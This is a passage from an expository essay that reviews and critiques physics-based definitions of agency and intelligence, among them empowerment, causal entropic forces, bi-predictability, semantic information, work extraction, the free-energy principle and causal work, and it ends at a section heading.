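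The horizon affects the score as much as the sensors do. An agent with a horizon of one step scores the same in the middle of a tiny room as in an open field, if the walls are just beyond its reach. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the 10 by 10 maze can get from any square to any other, so every square scores 6.64 bits. An agent that can reach every state, or sense everything, has no reason to prefer one place to another, a problem Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

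For continuous quantities, empowerment also depends on the choice of resolution. With no noise and perfectly precise sensors, empowerment is infinite. Rounding makes it finite but can create false differences. Suppose an agent can move 0.2 to the left or right along a line, and its position is rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it reaches 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so its empowerment is 1 bit. From 1.0 it reaches 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so its empowerment is zero. A physicist could avoid this by measuring the actual noise and sensor resolution. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which defines empowerment per joule, likewise fixes a horizon and a convention for resolution before calculating anything.

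### Empowerment of a ball

The ball in a bowl has no action channel. Its position and velocity determine how it pushes on the bowl, so an observer can list only one possible action. This gives $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, as most people would expect for a ball.

However, the ball's zero empowerment depends on a judgment about what the ball could have done. To calculate empowerment, an experimenter has to set the action from outside and record the effect. Suppose the experimenter puts the ball in one of 100 places and counts that placement as the ball's action. A moment later, the experimenter can still tell from the ball's position where it started, so the empowerment is up to 6.6 bits. Measured after the ball has settled at the bottom, it is zero. Most people would say that these bits measure the experimenter's control over the ball, not the ball's control over anything.

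The temperature and the last position of a thermostat's switch likewise determine what the switch does next, but the usual calculation treats it as free. This has some physical basis, because an engineer can flip the switch without changing anything else, whereas nobody can change the ball's push without moving the ball. If we accept the switch as an action, the thermostat has up to 1 bit over a horizon long enough for it to sense the heater's effect. It would still have that bit if someone wired it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, because cooling a cold room also controls the temperature.

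The chess program has 20 legal first moves, which give it 4.32 bits of empowerment with a horizon of one move. Checkmate ends the game and leaves the program with no moves, so a program that tried to keep its empowerment high would have a reason not to win. Salge and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a system maximising empowerment won't seek out a state that somebody else wants unless that state also has high empowerment.

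### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, made a bolder claim, that intelligent-looking behaviour could come from something like a physical force. An ordinary entropic force pushes a system towards conditions that more microscopic arrangements can produce. A stretched polymer chain pulls back, for instance, because there are more ways for it to be crumpled than straight. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced present arrangements with future paths. For a system now in state $x$, the entropy of its possible paths over a time $\tau$, and the resulting force, are

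$$S_c(x,\tau) = -k_B \sum_{\text{paths}} P(\text{path}\mid x)\,\ln P(\text{path}\mid x), \qquad F = T_c\,\nabla S_c.$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which gives entropy its physical units, and $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. For continuous paths, the sum is an integral. The force pushes the system towards states with a greater variety of possible futures.

In one simulation, the force pushed a particle to the middle of a box. In another, it moved a cart so that a pole hanging from it swung up and stayed upright. The proposed explanation is that an upright pole can easily be swung to any other angle. The pole stayed upright only when the force was strong enough to lift it and the horizon was longer than the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

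The tool-use simulation had a large disc, a small disc trapped in a tube too narrow for the large one to enter, and another small disc outside. Under the force, the large disc knocked the loose disc into the tube, which freed the trapped one, and then pushed the freed disc around. In a fourth simulation, two discs in separate compartments pulled opposite ends of a string at the same time, which brought a third disc within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer compared these results with tests that psychologists give to chimpanzees, crows and elephants.

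Inside Science quoted Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute calling the paper "provocative" and "not science as usual". In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) objected that the paper's main relations had already appeared in a simpler model by Canessa, and that its claim about maximising the diversity of future paths was "only partially true".

Kappen (2013) raised a more serious problem in *Comment*, arguing that the force should be zero. Suppose a particle moves one step left or right at random every second. Each step adds one bit to the entropy of its path wherever the particle is, so a ten-step path has 10 bits from every starting point. No starting point has more path entropy than another, so no force pushes the particle. Kappen proves the same for any system that moves in discrete steps with Gaussian noise, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the system's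 state. The simulated examples are of this kind.

Adding walls doesn't obviously produce a force. A particle that bounces off an elastic wall follows the mirror image of the path it would otherwise have taken, so Kappen argues that the bounce leaves the entropy unchanged. Walls that absorbed particles could produce a force, but the behaviour would then be due entirely to the walls, and Wissner-Gross and Freer's paper describes elastic ones. If time is continuous, the path entropy is infinite. A finite quantity that compares the system with some reference dynamics could replace it, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify a reference. Kappen allows that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation results, but not the particle or the pole. If Kappen is right, something other than the published definition must have made the simulated pole stand up.

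It is also unclear where the force would come from, since a real pole on an unpowered cart hangs down. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents might estimate the force by sampling possible futures from a learned model of the world. But an agent that does this is planning to increase path entropy. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) instead treats the principle as an assertion about an observer's knowledge. An observer who is as uncertain as possible about which path an animal will take gives every available path the same probability, and can then work out which choices the animal is likely to make now.

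Even if the force existed, having many possible futures would not give a system control over them. A leaf in a gusty wind has many possible futures and no influence over which one happens. Empowerment makes this distinction, because $I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid A)$ subtracts the variety that remains once the actions are known. Path entropy includes that variety. As a result, causal entropic forces vanish in a fully deterministic world, where an agent's control could be greatest.

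### Whether keeping options open is an aim

Klyubin and colleagues call empowerment a utility function and sum up maximising it as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". In the earlier notation for utilities, $u(\tau)$ could be the total empowerment of the states along a trajectory. A system that maximises this total has a goal in the ordinary sense. Unlike a reward-based definition, a definition based on empowerment gives every system the same goal, so nobody has to choose one for each system.

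That goal needs a justification. Salge and colleagues argue that having options is a proxy for being prepared, which is in turn a proxy for survival and reproduction. The proxy can fail. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an animal in permanent darkness that can produce flashes visible to its own eyes. Selecting for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flashes, even if the flashes were useless. The proposal to score systems by the resources they gather had a similar problem with a machine that answers one question and stops.

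Another measure without reward gives different advice about the pole. Predictive information is the mutual information between the past and the future of a system's sensor readings. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, used a version that looks one step ahead:

$$I(S_t;S_{t+1}) = H(S_{t+1}) - H(S_{t+1}\mid S_t).$$

The first term of predictive information measures how varied the readings are, and the second subtracts how unpredictable they are. A sensor that runs through four readings in a fixed order scores 2 bits. A sensor stuck on one reading scores zero, and so does one that jumps at random among all four. A balanced pole gives nearly constant readings, so a cart that maximised predictive information would keep the pole moving. For the same reason, a thermostat that holds a room very steady lowers its own score.

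Zahedi and colleagues tested whether adding predictive information to an ordinary reward helps a system learn. They chose balancing a pole as one of their three tasks because it conflicts with maximizing predictive information. On hard tasks, the combined reward made learning much faster but final performance worse, and they concluded that they couldn't generally recommend it.

Even without a reward, someone still has to decide which futures are better. In *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, Chen and Prokopenko (2024) call empowerment and predictive information "intrinsic utilities", meaning benefits that a system gets from its own organisation, whatever the external rewards. The name seems right, since both measures still rank some futures above others. They also point out that neither measure accounts for the energy a system uses.

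### Bi-predictability

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a ratio instead of an amount. Three of the five authors, including the first two, work at Semarx Research, a private company. If $S$ is what a system observes, $A$ its action and $S'$ the outcome, its bi-predictability is

$$P = \frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}.$$

For a system that takes no actions, $A$ drops out. $P$ can't exceed 0.5 in classical physics, because two things can't share more information than the smaller one contains, which is at most half of the total. If $S$ is a fair coin and $S'$ is an exact copy of it, they share 1 bit out of a total of 2, so $P = 0.5$. In entangled quantum systems, $P$ can reach 1.

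Hafez and colleagues say that the ceiling on $P$ is lower for systems that choose actions. Their proof gives 0.5 with or without actions, but their claim could be right for a system in a steady state. If $S$ and $S'$ each have entropy $h$ and the actions have entropy $a$, the shared information is at most $h$, so $P$ is at most $h/(2h+a)$, which is one third when $a = h$.

In 600 simulations, a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another and can move chaotically, scored about 0.48 on the measure. Trained programs that controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, scored only 0.33. In the second of two batches of pendulum simulations, the printed minimum (0.4757) is higher than the printed mean (0.4729), which is impossible. The same mean appears elsewhere in the paper, so the minimum is probably the misprint.

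A pendulum thus outscores a trained agent. Hafez and colleagues attribute the gap to the agent's freedom to act, but they also described the two systems at different levels of detail. In the published procedure, they divided each of the pendulum's variables into 16 intervals and each of the agent's into three, after four had given unreliable estimates. They also recorded the pendulum a thousand times a second. A pendulum hardly moves in a millisecond, so each state nearly always predicts the next. If they had recorded a chaotic pendulum once a minute, it would probably have scored close to zero.

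The runner's score of 0.33 could also come from dividing a small sample too finely, which Salge and colleagues warn makes mutual information look larger than it is. Hafez and colleagues calculated each score from 300 time steps. If every combination of values occurred only once in those steps, all three entropies and the shared information would equal $\log_2 300$, and $P$ would be one third whatever the runner did. Other figures in the paper show that the data weren't quite that sparse, but 0.33 is close enough to one third to call for caution.

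The most practical result concerns detecting disturbances. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the runner in eight ways, such as by making gravity 10 per cent stronger or adding noise to its observations. Over 168 trials, their monitor detected 89.3 per cent of the disturbances, compared with 44.0 per cent for one based on the reward. But their monitor raised an alarm if any of four quantities changed enough, and $P$ was only one of them, so it had more chances to detect each disturbance. Hafez and colleagues also say that they left five of their 21 trained programs out of the detection analysis, which doesn't fit the count of 168 trials, because testing all 21 programs on eight disturbances gives 168. Still, $P$ alone typically responded after 74 measurement windows and the reward after 184, which suggests that $P$ is a useful early warning.

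Detecting early that something has changed is different from measuring how well a system is doing. In conversations between language models, $P$ correlated significantly with the similarity of the texts in 29 of 34 conditions, but with another model's ratings of the texts' quality in only 15.

### From predictability to intelligence

Hafez and colleagues don't define intelligence as a high $P$, which is how they avoid calling the pendulum intelligent. They first set three conditions for agency. A system must have a choice, so that its state doesn't fully determine its action. The action must affect the outcome. And there must be an asymmetry between predicting forwards and backwards:

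$$\Delta H = H(S'\mid S,A) - H(S,A\mid S') \neq 0.$$

In a steady state, the asymmetry adds nothing to the first condition. The right-hand side simplifies to $H(S') - H(S,A)$. When $S$ and $S'$ have the same entropy, as they do in a steady state, this equals $-H(A\mid S)$, which is the amount of choice with a minus sign. For any passive system in a steady state, including a coin tossed repeatedly, $\Delta H$ is zero, so the pendulum's value of nearly zero doesn't test the theory.

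The choice condition gives odd results for the test systems. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position has no choice, so it is not an agent, however well it plays. A bacterium meets the condition because it tumbles at random. For the thermostat, the result depends on what the observer includes in $S$. Its heater may be on or off at 20 °C, so if $S$ is the temperature alone, the thermostat seems to have a choice and counts as an agent. If the observer adds one bit to $S$, the last position of the switch, the thermostat no longer has a choice and is not an agent.

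To be intelligent, an agent must also learn (that is, increase $I(S,A;S')$), monitor its own $P$, and adapt by changing what it can observe, do or bring about. By this standard, current language models and trained runners are agents but not intelligent, because nothing in them calculates $P$ and their designers fix what they can sense and do. These three requirements largely determine which systems count as intelligent, and whether a system meets them can depend on where an observer draws its boundary. For example, Hafez and colleagues attach a separate program to the runner to calculate $P$, and an observer who counts that program as part of the runner can say that the runner monitors itself.

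It is also unclear why an intelligent system should have to monitor this particular ratio. Hafez and colleagues note that the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, receives copies of both sensory signals and motor commands, but they don't claim that it calculates $P$.

The paper's definition of learning also requires a purpose. A runner could increase the information shared between its actions and their outcomes by waving its legs in varied but predictable ways, without getting anywhere. The paper's criteria therefore require the increase to be "towards objective", and it cites the runners' training to maximise reward as evidence that they learned.

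## Survival and extracted work as physical substitutes for a goal

Physics might supply the objective that Hafez and colleagues' definition of learning requires. An experimenter can measure whether a system goes on existing and how much useful work it extracts from its surroundings, without asking what the system is for.

### Information that a system needs in order to persist

A chemical trace inside a bacterium may carry information about where the sugar is and also about things that make no difference to the cell. Mutual information counts both kinds equally. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, count only the information a system needs to keep existing. They call this semantic information, meaning information that matters to the system itself.

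A definition of meaningful information that applies to any physical system, including a rock or a hurricane, can't rely on either of two existing approaches. Economists value information by how much it raises a utility function, but an outsider assigns that function. Some philosophers of biology appeal to evolution instead, and say that a small black spot in a frog's visual field means "fly" because snapping at such spots helped the frog's ancestors eat. This approach doesn't cover things that never evolved, and it depends on a system's history instead of its present dynamics.

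The calculation starts with a viability function, which measures the extent to which a system still exists at a later time $\tau$. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative entropy of the system's state, $V = -H(X_\tau)$. The atoms of a living bacterium can be arranged in far fewer ways than those of a dead one. By one estimate they cite, all the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* cell outnumber the living ones by a factor of about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$. A cell with high entropy is therefore very unlikely to be alive, but low entropy doesn't guarantee life, since a bacterium frozen solid also has low entropy. They add that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could count as persisting by this measure even while turning into something else.

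The next step is to scramble the correlations between the system and its environment. Each state of the system and each state of the environment stays as common as before, but the experimenter now pairs them at random. The same dynamics then run forward from the real start and from the scrambled one. The value of the information is the difference in viability at the end:

$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}} = H(X_\tau^{\text{scrambled}}) - H(X_\tau^{\text{actual}}).$$

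If we swap rocks between fields, about as many will have crumbled after a year as if we had left them alone. A hurricane moved to a different patch of warm sea will be much the same an hour later. But birds that have hidden food for the winter will starve more often if we move them to a strange forest, because their memories will no longer match the hiding places. The value of information is therefore low for the rocks and the hurricane and high for the birds.

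### A bacterium with sugar on one side

Suppose that sugar is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a bacterium, and that the chemical trace registers the correct side, so the bacterium swims there and lives. For simplicity, let a living cell have an entropy of zero and a dead one 100 bits. When the trace matches the sugar's location, every cell lives and the final entropy is zero. If the trace is instead paired with the location at random, half the cells swim the wrong way and die. The final entropy is then 1 bit for the uncertainty about whether a cell is alive plus half of 100 bits, or 51 bits. One bit of information about the sugar therefore increases viability by 51 bits.

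The trace might also carry 1,000 bits about things that never affect the cell. To separate the useful part, Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the most thorough scrambling that leaves viability unchanged. The information that remains is the semantic information, which here is 1 bit out of 1,001.

Their own simulation has an agent in the middle of a row of five squares, with food equally likely to be on any of them. The agent knows where the food is, which takes $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. Because it can eat from a neighbouring square, it can reach food on any of the three central squares immediately. It therefore needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between, which takes 1.37 bits. Scrambling everything the agent knows about the food's location lowers its viability by 22.1 bits. In a variant, the agent moves away from where it believes the food is, so its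 knowledge harms it and the value of its information is −13.7 bits.

These values depend heavily on how much entropy a death adds, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert set at 100 bits. At 1,000 bits, the value for the food-seeking agent would be roughly ten times as large. (An appendix omits the minus sign from this model's viability formula, which would make death the most viable state. This must be a misprint, because the results fit the formula with the sign.) For a real cell, the entropy of death is a physical quantity, but it still depends on the level of description.

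### What an observer still has to choose

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist supplies the viability function, and they consider two alternatives to their own. One is the probability that the system is in a specified set of living states, but nobody can list those states even for *E. coli*. The other is the system's distance from thermal equilibrium. This may be undefined for a system between a hot source and a cold one, such as a layer of fluid above a heater, because the system has no equilibrium state to measure from.

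The value of information also depends on the timescale. Knowing where food is hidden does not help a bird survive the next second. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a timescale between 100 milliseconds, about the fastest human reaction time, and 100 years. The initial distribution can change the value too. If the sugar is always on the right, its location is never uncertain, so there is no mutual information to scramble and the value is zero, even though the bacterium swims exactly as before.

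An observer must also decide which information to scramble. A real bacterium may start with no information about the sugar and gain that information while swimming, in which case scrambling the initial information has no effect. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second version handles this case by scrambling the flow of information from the environment to the system at every step.

They suggest that a computer could make some of these choices by trying different boundaries, timescales and initial distributions and keeping those that give the most semantic information. The more semantic information a system had, the more it would count as an agent. This is attractive because the calculation would produce the boundary, whereas most of the definitions so far need one at the start.

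However, Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which quantity to maximise. The agent that avoids food and the one that seeks it both have 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the information has negative value for the agent that avoids food. A search for agents could also pick out rocks. If limestone rocks always start in clean water and granite ones always start in acid, scrambling the pairs puts half the limestone in acid, where it dissolves. The kind of rock therefore counts as valuable information about the water. The step-by-step version probably avoids this result, because neither kind of rock gains useful information over time.

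The four test systems would probably score as follows.

| System | What happens after scrambling | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | it settles at the bottom anyway | zero once it has settled |
| Thermostat | the device lasts equally long, whatever the room does | about zero, unless the boundary includes pipes that can freeze |
| Bacterium in a sugar gradient | it swims the wrong way more often | high when sugar is scarce |
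| Chess program | it plays badly but continues to exist | zero |

The ball gets the score most people would expect, without anyone ruling it out by hand. The chess program's score is harder to accept. Its information about the board could make it unbeatable and still count for nothing in its score, unless somebody deletes programs that lose. Kolchinsky and Wolpert can reply that they set out to define meaning and agency, and suggest their measures as part of a definition of life. Their proposal would need something more to measure intelligence.

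### Work from a patterned tape

*Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production* (Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu, 2021) considers devices that read a sequence of physical symbols and extract work from any pattern in it. It gives every candidate a copy of the same sequence and selects the one that extracts the most work. Among efficient devices, this is the one with the best predictive model of the sequence.

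A single gas molecule in a box shows why. The molecule represents a 0 if it is in the left half and a 1 if it is in the right, and a movable partition separates the halves. If a device assigns probability 0.9 to a 0, it slides the partition until the left side takes up 90 per cent of the box, and then removes it. If the molecule is on the left, it pushes the partition as its space grows from 50 to 90 per cent of the box, and the device gains work. If the molecule is on the right, the device must do work to squeeze it from 50 per cent into 10. In units of $k_BT\ln 2$, where $T$ is the temperature, the work gained is $1 + \log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the device assigned to the actual symbol.

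Suppose that a device can predict the next symbol correctly nine times in ten. Its average work depends on how confident it is.

| Confidence in each prediction | Work when right | Work when wrong | Average work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | −2.32 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −5.64 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | −∞ | −∞ |

The device does best when its confidence matches how often it is right. For a sequence $y$ of $L$ symbols, each with $n$ possible values, the general formula is

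$$W = k_BT\,\bigl[\ln P_\theta(y) + L\ln n\bigr],$$

where $P_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the device's model $\theta$ gives to the whole sequence. The second term is the same for every device, so ranking devices by work is the same as ranking models by how probable they make the data. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and it is a standard way of fitting models in machine learning.

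Memory helps a device extract more work when the pattern extends over time. In the sequence 010101…, each symbol on its own looks like a coin toss, so a device without memory extracts no work. A device that remembers the previous symbol extracts nothing from the first symbol and a full unit of work from each one after that.

The result covers only devices that waste as little energy as possible given what their model predicts. A device with a perfect model and a sticky partition could extract less work than one with a mediocre model and a smooth partition. The device must also get its energy from the sequence it predicts. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a hamburger that contains a million joules and is equally likely to be in either of two places. One bit about its location increases the energy a person can expect to get by half a million joules on average, while acquiring the bit at room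 temperature takes at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. But someone who is 60 per cent sure of the right place goes there and gets the same energy as someone who is 99 per cent sure. Work therefore doesn't exactly match likelihood for a bacterium looking for sugar, because it gets its energy from the sugar and not from the pattern of its readings.

### Devices that learn too much

A device that extracts the most work from a past sequence may not do well on the next one. In a follow-up paper, *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (2024), Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues trained simulated devices with one, two or three memory states on up to 100 symbols from a random source. Devices with more memory extracted more work in training. A device with enough memory could store the entire training sequence, predict it with certainty and extract the maximum possible work.

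They then calculated how much work each device would extract from further symbols from the same source. For the three-state device, this was minus infinity after training sequences of up to about 50 symbols. One of the symbols had never appeared while the device was in a particular memory state, so the device gave that symbol a probability of zero in that state. In the box example, it would have to squeeze the molecule into no space. After about 100 symbols, the same device came close to the best possible performance, so the extra memory was worth having once there was enough data.

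The proposed remedy is to subtract the energy needed to set up each device's predictions from the work it extracts. This energy becomes enormous as any probability approaches zero. Subtracting it has the same effect as adding $\alpha$ imaginary sightings of every symbol to the real counts. If $\alpha = 1$, a symbol that has not appeared in eight readings gets a probability of 1/10 instead of zero. The subtraction has a physical basis, but the experimenter chooses $\alpha$. Someone also has to decide that future work matters more than past work, since the two standards can select different devices.

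It is also unclear how often anything outside a laboratory selects for extracted work. The 2021 paper cites evidence that some driven systems evolve towards producing more work, and asks whether this is a natural tendency. The 2024 paper says that maximum work production is "by no means guaranteed" in physical processes generally.

### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle is a more ambitious proposal. It began with the idea that any recognisable system must keep itself in a low-entropy state against forces that would disperse it (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021, *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*). According to its developed form, if such a system has a suitable boundary, one can interpret its inside as inferring what is going on outside.

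The theory divides the world into external states $\psi$, sensory states $s$, active states $a$ and internal states $\lambda$. For a cell, the sensory and active states might be parts of its membrane. Together they form a Markov blanket, which means that once we know their values, the outside gives us no further information about the inside. Let $p^*$ be the proportion of time that the whole system spends in each state in the long run. The theory also assigns to each internal state a set of probabilities for the external states, $q(\psi \mid \lambda)$, which it treats as the system's beliefs. The free energy is

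$$F = -\ln p^*(s,a,\lambda) + D\bigl[q(\psi \mid \lambda)\,\|\,p^*(\psi \mid s,a,\lambda)\bigr].$$

The first term is large when the system is in a state it rarely occupies. The second measures how far the beliefs are from the correct probabilities, and is zero when they match. For example, if sugar is on the right with probability 0.9 but the cell's internal state corresponds to a belief of 0.5, the second term is 0.51 nats. According to the principle, internal and active states change as if to reduce $F$. The system therefore seems to improve its beliefs and act to stay in its usual states.

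In Levine's account of prediction-based agents, someone had to specify which observations a creature would like to receive. Here, the long-run frequency of each observation determines this instead. A creature that spends nearly all its time at 37 °C counts as expecting 37 °C, and an observer can find this out with a thermometer.

### Problems in the derivation

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, went through the original derivation step by step and found that different papers define the Markov blanket differently. Some require that external states never directly affect internal states, and others that the two are statistically independent given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues constructed examples showing that neither requirement implies the other. Adding a further condition from the later papers to the first requirement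 means that sensory states can no longer directly affect internal states, so it is doubtful whether they are sensory at all.

They also give a counterexample to the central claim that suitable beliefs $q$ always exist. Letting $q$ depend on the sensory and active states as well would rescue the claim but make it trivially true, since we could define the beliefs to be the correct probabilities. A further step in the argument is to infer that the second term of $F$ is zero because its slope is zero, but a term that stayed at 0.51 everywhere would also have zero slope.

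Biehl and colleagues accept that the general ideas may still be worth pursuing. Their criticisms don't affect models that assume an agent minimises free energy, but those models can't show that such agents arise from physics alone.

Aguilera and colleagues tested the principle on the simplest systems it could apply to, which have linear equations, random noise and weak connections between their parts. The conditions it depends on held only for a very narrow range of parameter values, and they required a symmetry between perception and action that living things rarely have.

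Aguilera and colleagues also object that the derivation confuses the average rate of change with the change in the average. Suppose a ball is rolling back and forth in a bowl. It passes the centre moving left half the time and right half the time, so its average velocity there is zero. But the ball is moving every time it passes, and to predict where it will go next we need to know where it came from. In the same way, an average over everything a system might be doing, given only the present state of its boundary, leaves out the history that determines its behaviour. According to later versions of the theory, systems only look like they are inferring on average, and Aguilera and colleagues think we can learn little from this about any individual organism.

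In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) welcomed the critique and agreed that earlier papers had described the change in a system's most likely state ambiguously. But they argued that Aguilera and colleagues had misinterpreted free energy and surprise, especially where each reaches its minimum. They also said that understanding of the theory had improved considerably since the critique first circulated, partly because of the discussion it provoked.

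Even if the derivation of the free-energy principle were sound, using the principle to define intelligence would be a problem. The temperature inside a rock follows the weather, and the rock's surface lies between the two. If the rock met the principle's technical conditions, its inner temperature would count as a belief about the weather. The principle would then resemble the proof that every system has some goal description. It would describe both rocks and people but give no reason to call one more intelligent than the other.

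### Lasting without learning, and dying on purpose

A rock can last a billion years without learning anything, so persistence alone is a poor measure of intelligence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's proposal avoids this problem because it measures how much a system's persistence depends on information, and the rock would last just as long without any.

Organisms that die for their offspring are harder to handle. A female octopus stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. Her information about the eggs shortens her life, so its value is negative if the boundary encloses only her, as it is for the simulated agent that runs away from food, but positive if the boundary encloses her whole lineage. Most biologists would prefer the second answer, but it relies on evolutionary success, a standard that Kolchinsky and Wolpert had set aside because it applies only to things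 that evolve. A homing torpedo also destroys itself sooner when it has better information about its target, and it has no lineage that could make that information valuable.

### Whether survival is a goal under another name

One reason to call survival a goal is that the minus sign in the viability function is the observer's choice. The laws of physics apply equally to living and dead bacteria. An observer could remove the minus sign and give the highest score to whatever uses information to fall apart fastest, and the calculation would be just as exact. Similarly, an experimenter measuring extracted work could select the device that wastes the most energy. Like empowerment, a viability function gives every system the same goal.

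Kolchinsky and Wolpert anticipate the comparison and point to three differences. A viability function applies to any physical system, whereas most utility functions make sense only in a particular situation. Survival is also necessary for achieving almost any other goal over a long period. Finally, it may be possible to derive the viability function from the dynamics, by finding the states to which the system and its surroundings tend to return. The first two differences make survival a convenient standard, but it is still a goal. The third would be an advance, although it would face the same difficulty as inferring goals from behaviour, since a ball in a bowl also tends to return to the bottom.

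Ushveridze (2016), in *Can Turing machine be curious about its Turing test results?*, argues that an intelligent system must need to learn, not just be able to. A machine that got all its energy from correctly predicted information would have this need, because it would stop if its predictions were poor. The energy available is tiny, about 24 billionths of a joule per terabyte at room temperature, but the pressure to predict well would come from the way the machine works, and nobody would have to hand out rewards. However, a machine can need fuel to run even though nothing in physics makes running better than stopping.

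The best argument on the other side is that dependence is a physical fact whether or not anyone cares about the result. An engineer can establish that a roof would fall without a certain beam, whether or not anyone wants it to stand. Likewise, the claim that a bacterium would die without certain information describes what would happen in an experiment and contains no preference. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's formula measures this kind of dependence.

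That argument succeeds, but it applies equally well to other outcomes. An experimenter could scramble a torpedo's information about its target and measure how much less often it hit the ship, or scramble a chess program's record of the board and count its extra losses. Those measurements wouldn't depend on preferences either. Survival differs from these outcomes because systems that fail at it disappear, so the ones we find tend to be good at it without anyone having selected them. This explains why the world contains so many things that last, but these include rocks as well as bacteria.

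## Physical work and learning per unit of information or energy

A rock lasts without doing or learning anything, so another group of proposals measures how much a system does or learns per unit of information processed or energy used. Fagan divides the work an agent brings about in its surroundings by the information it irreversibly processes. Other proposals measure the bits a system learns, or the control it has, per joule. All of them draw on Rolf Landauer's 1961 result about the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

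### The cost of erasing a bit

The box with one gas molecule can serve as a one-bit memory. Erasing it means setting it to 0, with the molecule on the left, whatever it held before. To do that, someone can take out the partition and use a piston to push the molecule into the left half. Halving the volume of a one-molecule gas at temperature $T$ takes at least

$$k_BT\ln 2 \approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules at 300 K},$$

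and this energy ends up as heat. Swapping 0 and 1 has no such minimum cost, because each final state comes from only one starting state and a second swap restores it. In erasure, two starting states lead to the same final state. As when the ball settles in its bowl, the lost distinction passes into the surroundings with the heat.

Fagan counts information in nats. A bit is 0.69 nats, so the minimum cost per nat is $k_BT$, or $4.1\times10^{-21}$ joules. Fagan also extends the bound to physical quantities other than heat. For a detector that measures a quantum system, for example, the minimum depends on Planck's constant and the detector's measuring frequency. The definition of intelligence doesn't depend on the paper's further claims about gravity and consciousness.

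### Causal work

Fagan's agent affects its environment only through ports. Let $A$ be the environment's capacity to do work, which includes things like unburnt fuel and raised weights. The agent adds $W_{\text{port}}$ by doing work on the environment, while burning, friction and similar processes dissipate an amount $D$. Over some period, the capacity therefore changes by

$$\Delta A = W_{\text{port}} - D.$$

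The passive baseline is the same environment with nothing coming through the port from the agent. It dissipates $D_0$, so its capacity changes by $-D_0$. The part of the change that the agent caused is the difference between the two, $W_{\text{port}} - D + D_0$. Fagan defines causal work as the work the agent put in minus this change in capacity:

$$W_{\text{causal}} = W_{\text{port}} - (W_{\text{port}} - D + D_0) = D - D_0.$$

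Causal work is therefore the extra energy that the environment dissipates because of the agent. If someone uses 100 joules to push a boulder off a cliff, and it releases another 50,000 joules as it falls, the causal work is 50,100 joules. If the same person uses 50,000 joules to lift the boulder back up without friction, the causal work is zero, because the environment has stored the energy instead of dissipating it. Bursting a dam would therefore count as a much greater achievement than filling the reservoir behind it, which would count as none.

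An agent's intelligence over the period is

$$\chi = \frac{W_{\text{causal}}}{I_{\text{irr}}},$$

where $I_{\text{irr}}$ is the number of nats that the agent irreversibly processes. Fagan calculates this number from the entropy the agent produces. For an agent that simply gives off heat $Q$ at temperature $T$, it is $Q/(k_BT)$, so

$$\chi = k_BT\,\frac{W_{\text{causal}}}{Q}.$$

At a given temperature, then, ranking agents by joules per nat is the same as ranking them by how much extra energy they dissipate outside themselves for each joule they dissipate inside. The comparison no longer depends on information, since a joule lost to friction in a hinge counts as much as a joule used to erase memory.

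An observer could count only the erased bits instead of the heat. Fagan does this for a digital counter, where each reset of a $B$-bit register dissipates at least $B\ln 2$ nats. Real chips give off far more heat than Landauer's minimum, so a chip gets a much higher intelligence score when the observer counts erased bits than when the observer counts heat.

### With and without a goal

Fagan introduces intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns irreversible information processing into goal-directed work. But the formula in section 3.1 uses causal work, which involves no goal. A second formula, $W_{\text{goal}}/I_{\text{irr}}$, gives a goal-directed score. Fagan gets $W_{\text{goal}}$ with a projection operator that picks out the goal-relevant part of the agent's effect. The goals are "externally specified", so an observer supplies them.

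An earlier version of the paper gives only the goal-directed definition. It represents a goal by a function $G$ of the states of the agent and environment. $G$ is lower the closer those states are to the goal, and goal-directed work is the expected fall in $G$. In one example, a device must recognise the frequency of a signal, and $G$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The "work" in a correct answer is then 1, which isn't measured in joules.

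Later parts of the revised paper still describe intelligence as goal-directed work per nat, probably because Fagan changed the definition and left some of the old wording. The change matters for the objection from physics because $G$ requires the observer to supply both the goal and the unit of measurement, while causal work needs neither. Anyone who can measure energy and run the passive baseline can determine causal work. Fagan acknowledges the disadvantage that the undirected score includes "undirected macroscopic disruption".

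### A match in a dry forest

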